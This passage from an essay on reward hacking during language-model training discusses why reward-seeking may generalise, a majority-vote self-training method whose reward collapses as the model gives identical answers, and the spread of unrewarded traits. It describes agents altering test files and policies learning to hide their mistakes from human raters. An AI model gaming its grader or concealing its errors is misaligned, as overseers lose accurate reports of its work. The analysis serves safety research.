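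This depends on assumptions that the essay itself calls unrealistic. Reward-seeking has to give better results on average at the start and carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also leaves out the effort of reasoning about a grader, and one reader objected that a policy might do better to put that effort into improving its ordinary skills. Many useful habits, such as careful arithmetic, are also general, so variety should favour them too.

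Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives this kind of reasoning a more formal basis. Teun van der Weij and colleagues break down changes in how often a model shows a trait into the pressures that cause them. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like the one about variety. If that argument holds, developers who add environments to make agents more capable are also making reward-seeking more likely.

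### Whether comparisons are to blame

The o3 versions, Golechha's models and Wu's agents all trained on automatic checks, so human comparisons can't be the only cause of reward gaming. Gaming can happen even without a grader outside the model. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model answers each problem several times, and the answers that agree with the majority earn a reward.

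Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer works at first, because that answer is often right. Then accuracy falls sharply as the model learns that it can always agree with itself by giving the same answer to whole batches of different problems. The result resembles the review-trained policy from 2019 that answered every excerpt with nearly the same string, although no person or reward model was involved here.

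Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the reward could change only the reasoning before it. They also showed the model two of its solutions and asked for a short final answer, which gave them more votes without generating more long solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers and 41.4% for the best version trained on majority votes.

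Training on the correct answers needed no such protection. A score is hard to game if the only practical way to raise it is to do the task, and a known answer comes closer to meeting that condition than a majority vote or a labeller's opinion. Tests for programs are somewhere in between, and are reliable when they cover what the program should do and the agent can't alter them.

Even a sound score can strengthen traits that nobody intended. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a policy only for the quality of its actions, which also had a second trait that did not affect the reward. Training made this trait more common when it was more common among good actions, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones. The paper describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average level of a trait changes according to its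 covariance with success. For example, if confident reports accompany 60% of an agent's successful runs and 40% of its failures, training on test results will make confident reports more common, even though the tests don't check the reports.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to the training of a full-sized model. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $f$ of the model's attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch strengthens it by an amount proportional to

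$$f\times\bar A.$$

A habit found in half of all attempts with an average advantage of 0.1 grows faster at first than a trick found in 1% of attempts with an average advantage of 2, because early growth depends on frequency multiplied by average advantage (0.05 versus 0.02). The trick catches up as it becomes more common, which may be why cheating can seem to appear suddenly. The same rule gives developers some control, since they can change the reward so that the bad behaviour has a negative advantage. In the Beam team's data, such changes accurately predicted how far misbehaviour fell.

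Training a policy on human comparisons rewards it for making its mistakes hard for people to notice, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators found. A policy that cheats on tests has no incentive to hide the cheating unless someone also reads its work and penalizes what they find, so a reviewer who opens the altered test file can often see what it did. An agent trained on both tests and human approval could learn to cheat and to hide it.

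Better tests would remove many opportunities to cheat, but not reward-seeking itself. With a perfect grader, a model optimizing for the task would earn the same rewards throughout training as one optimizing for the grade. The two would behave differently only on ungraded work, which includes most of what people want agents to do.
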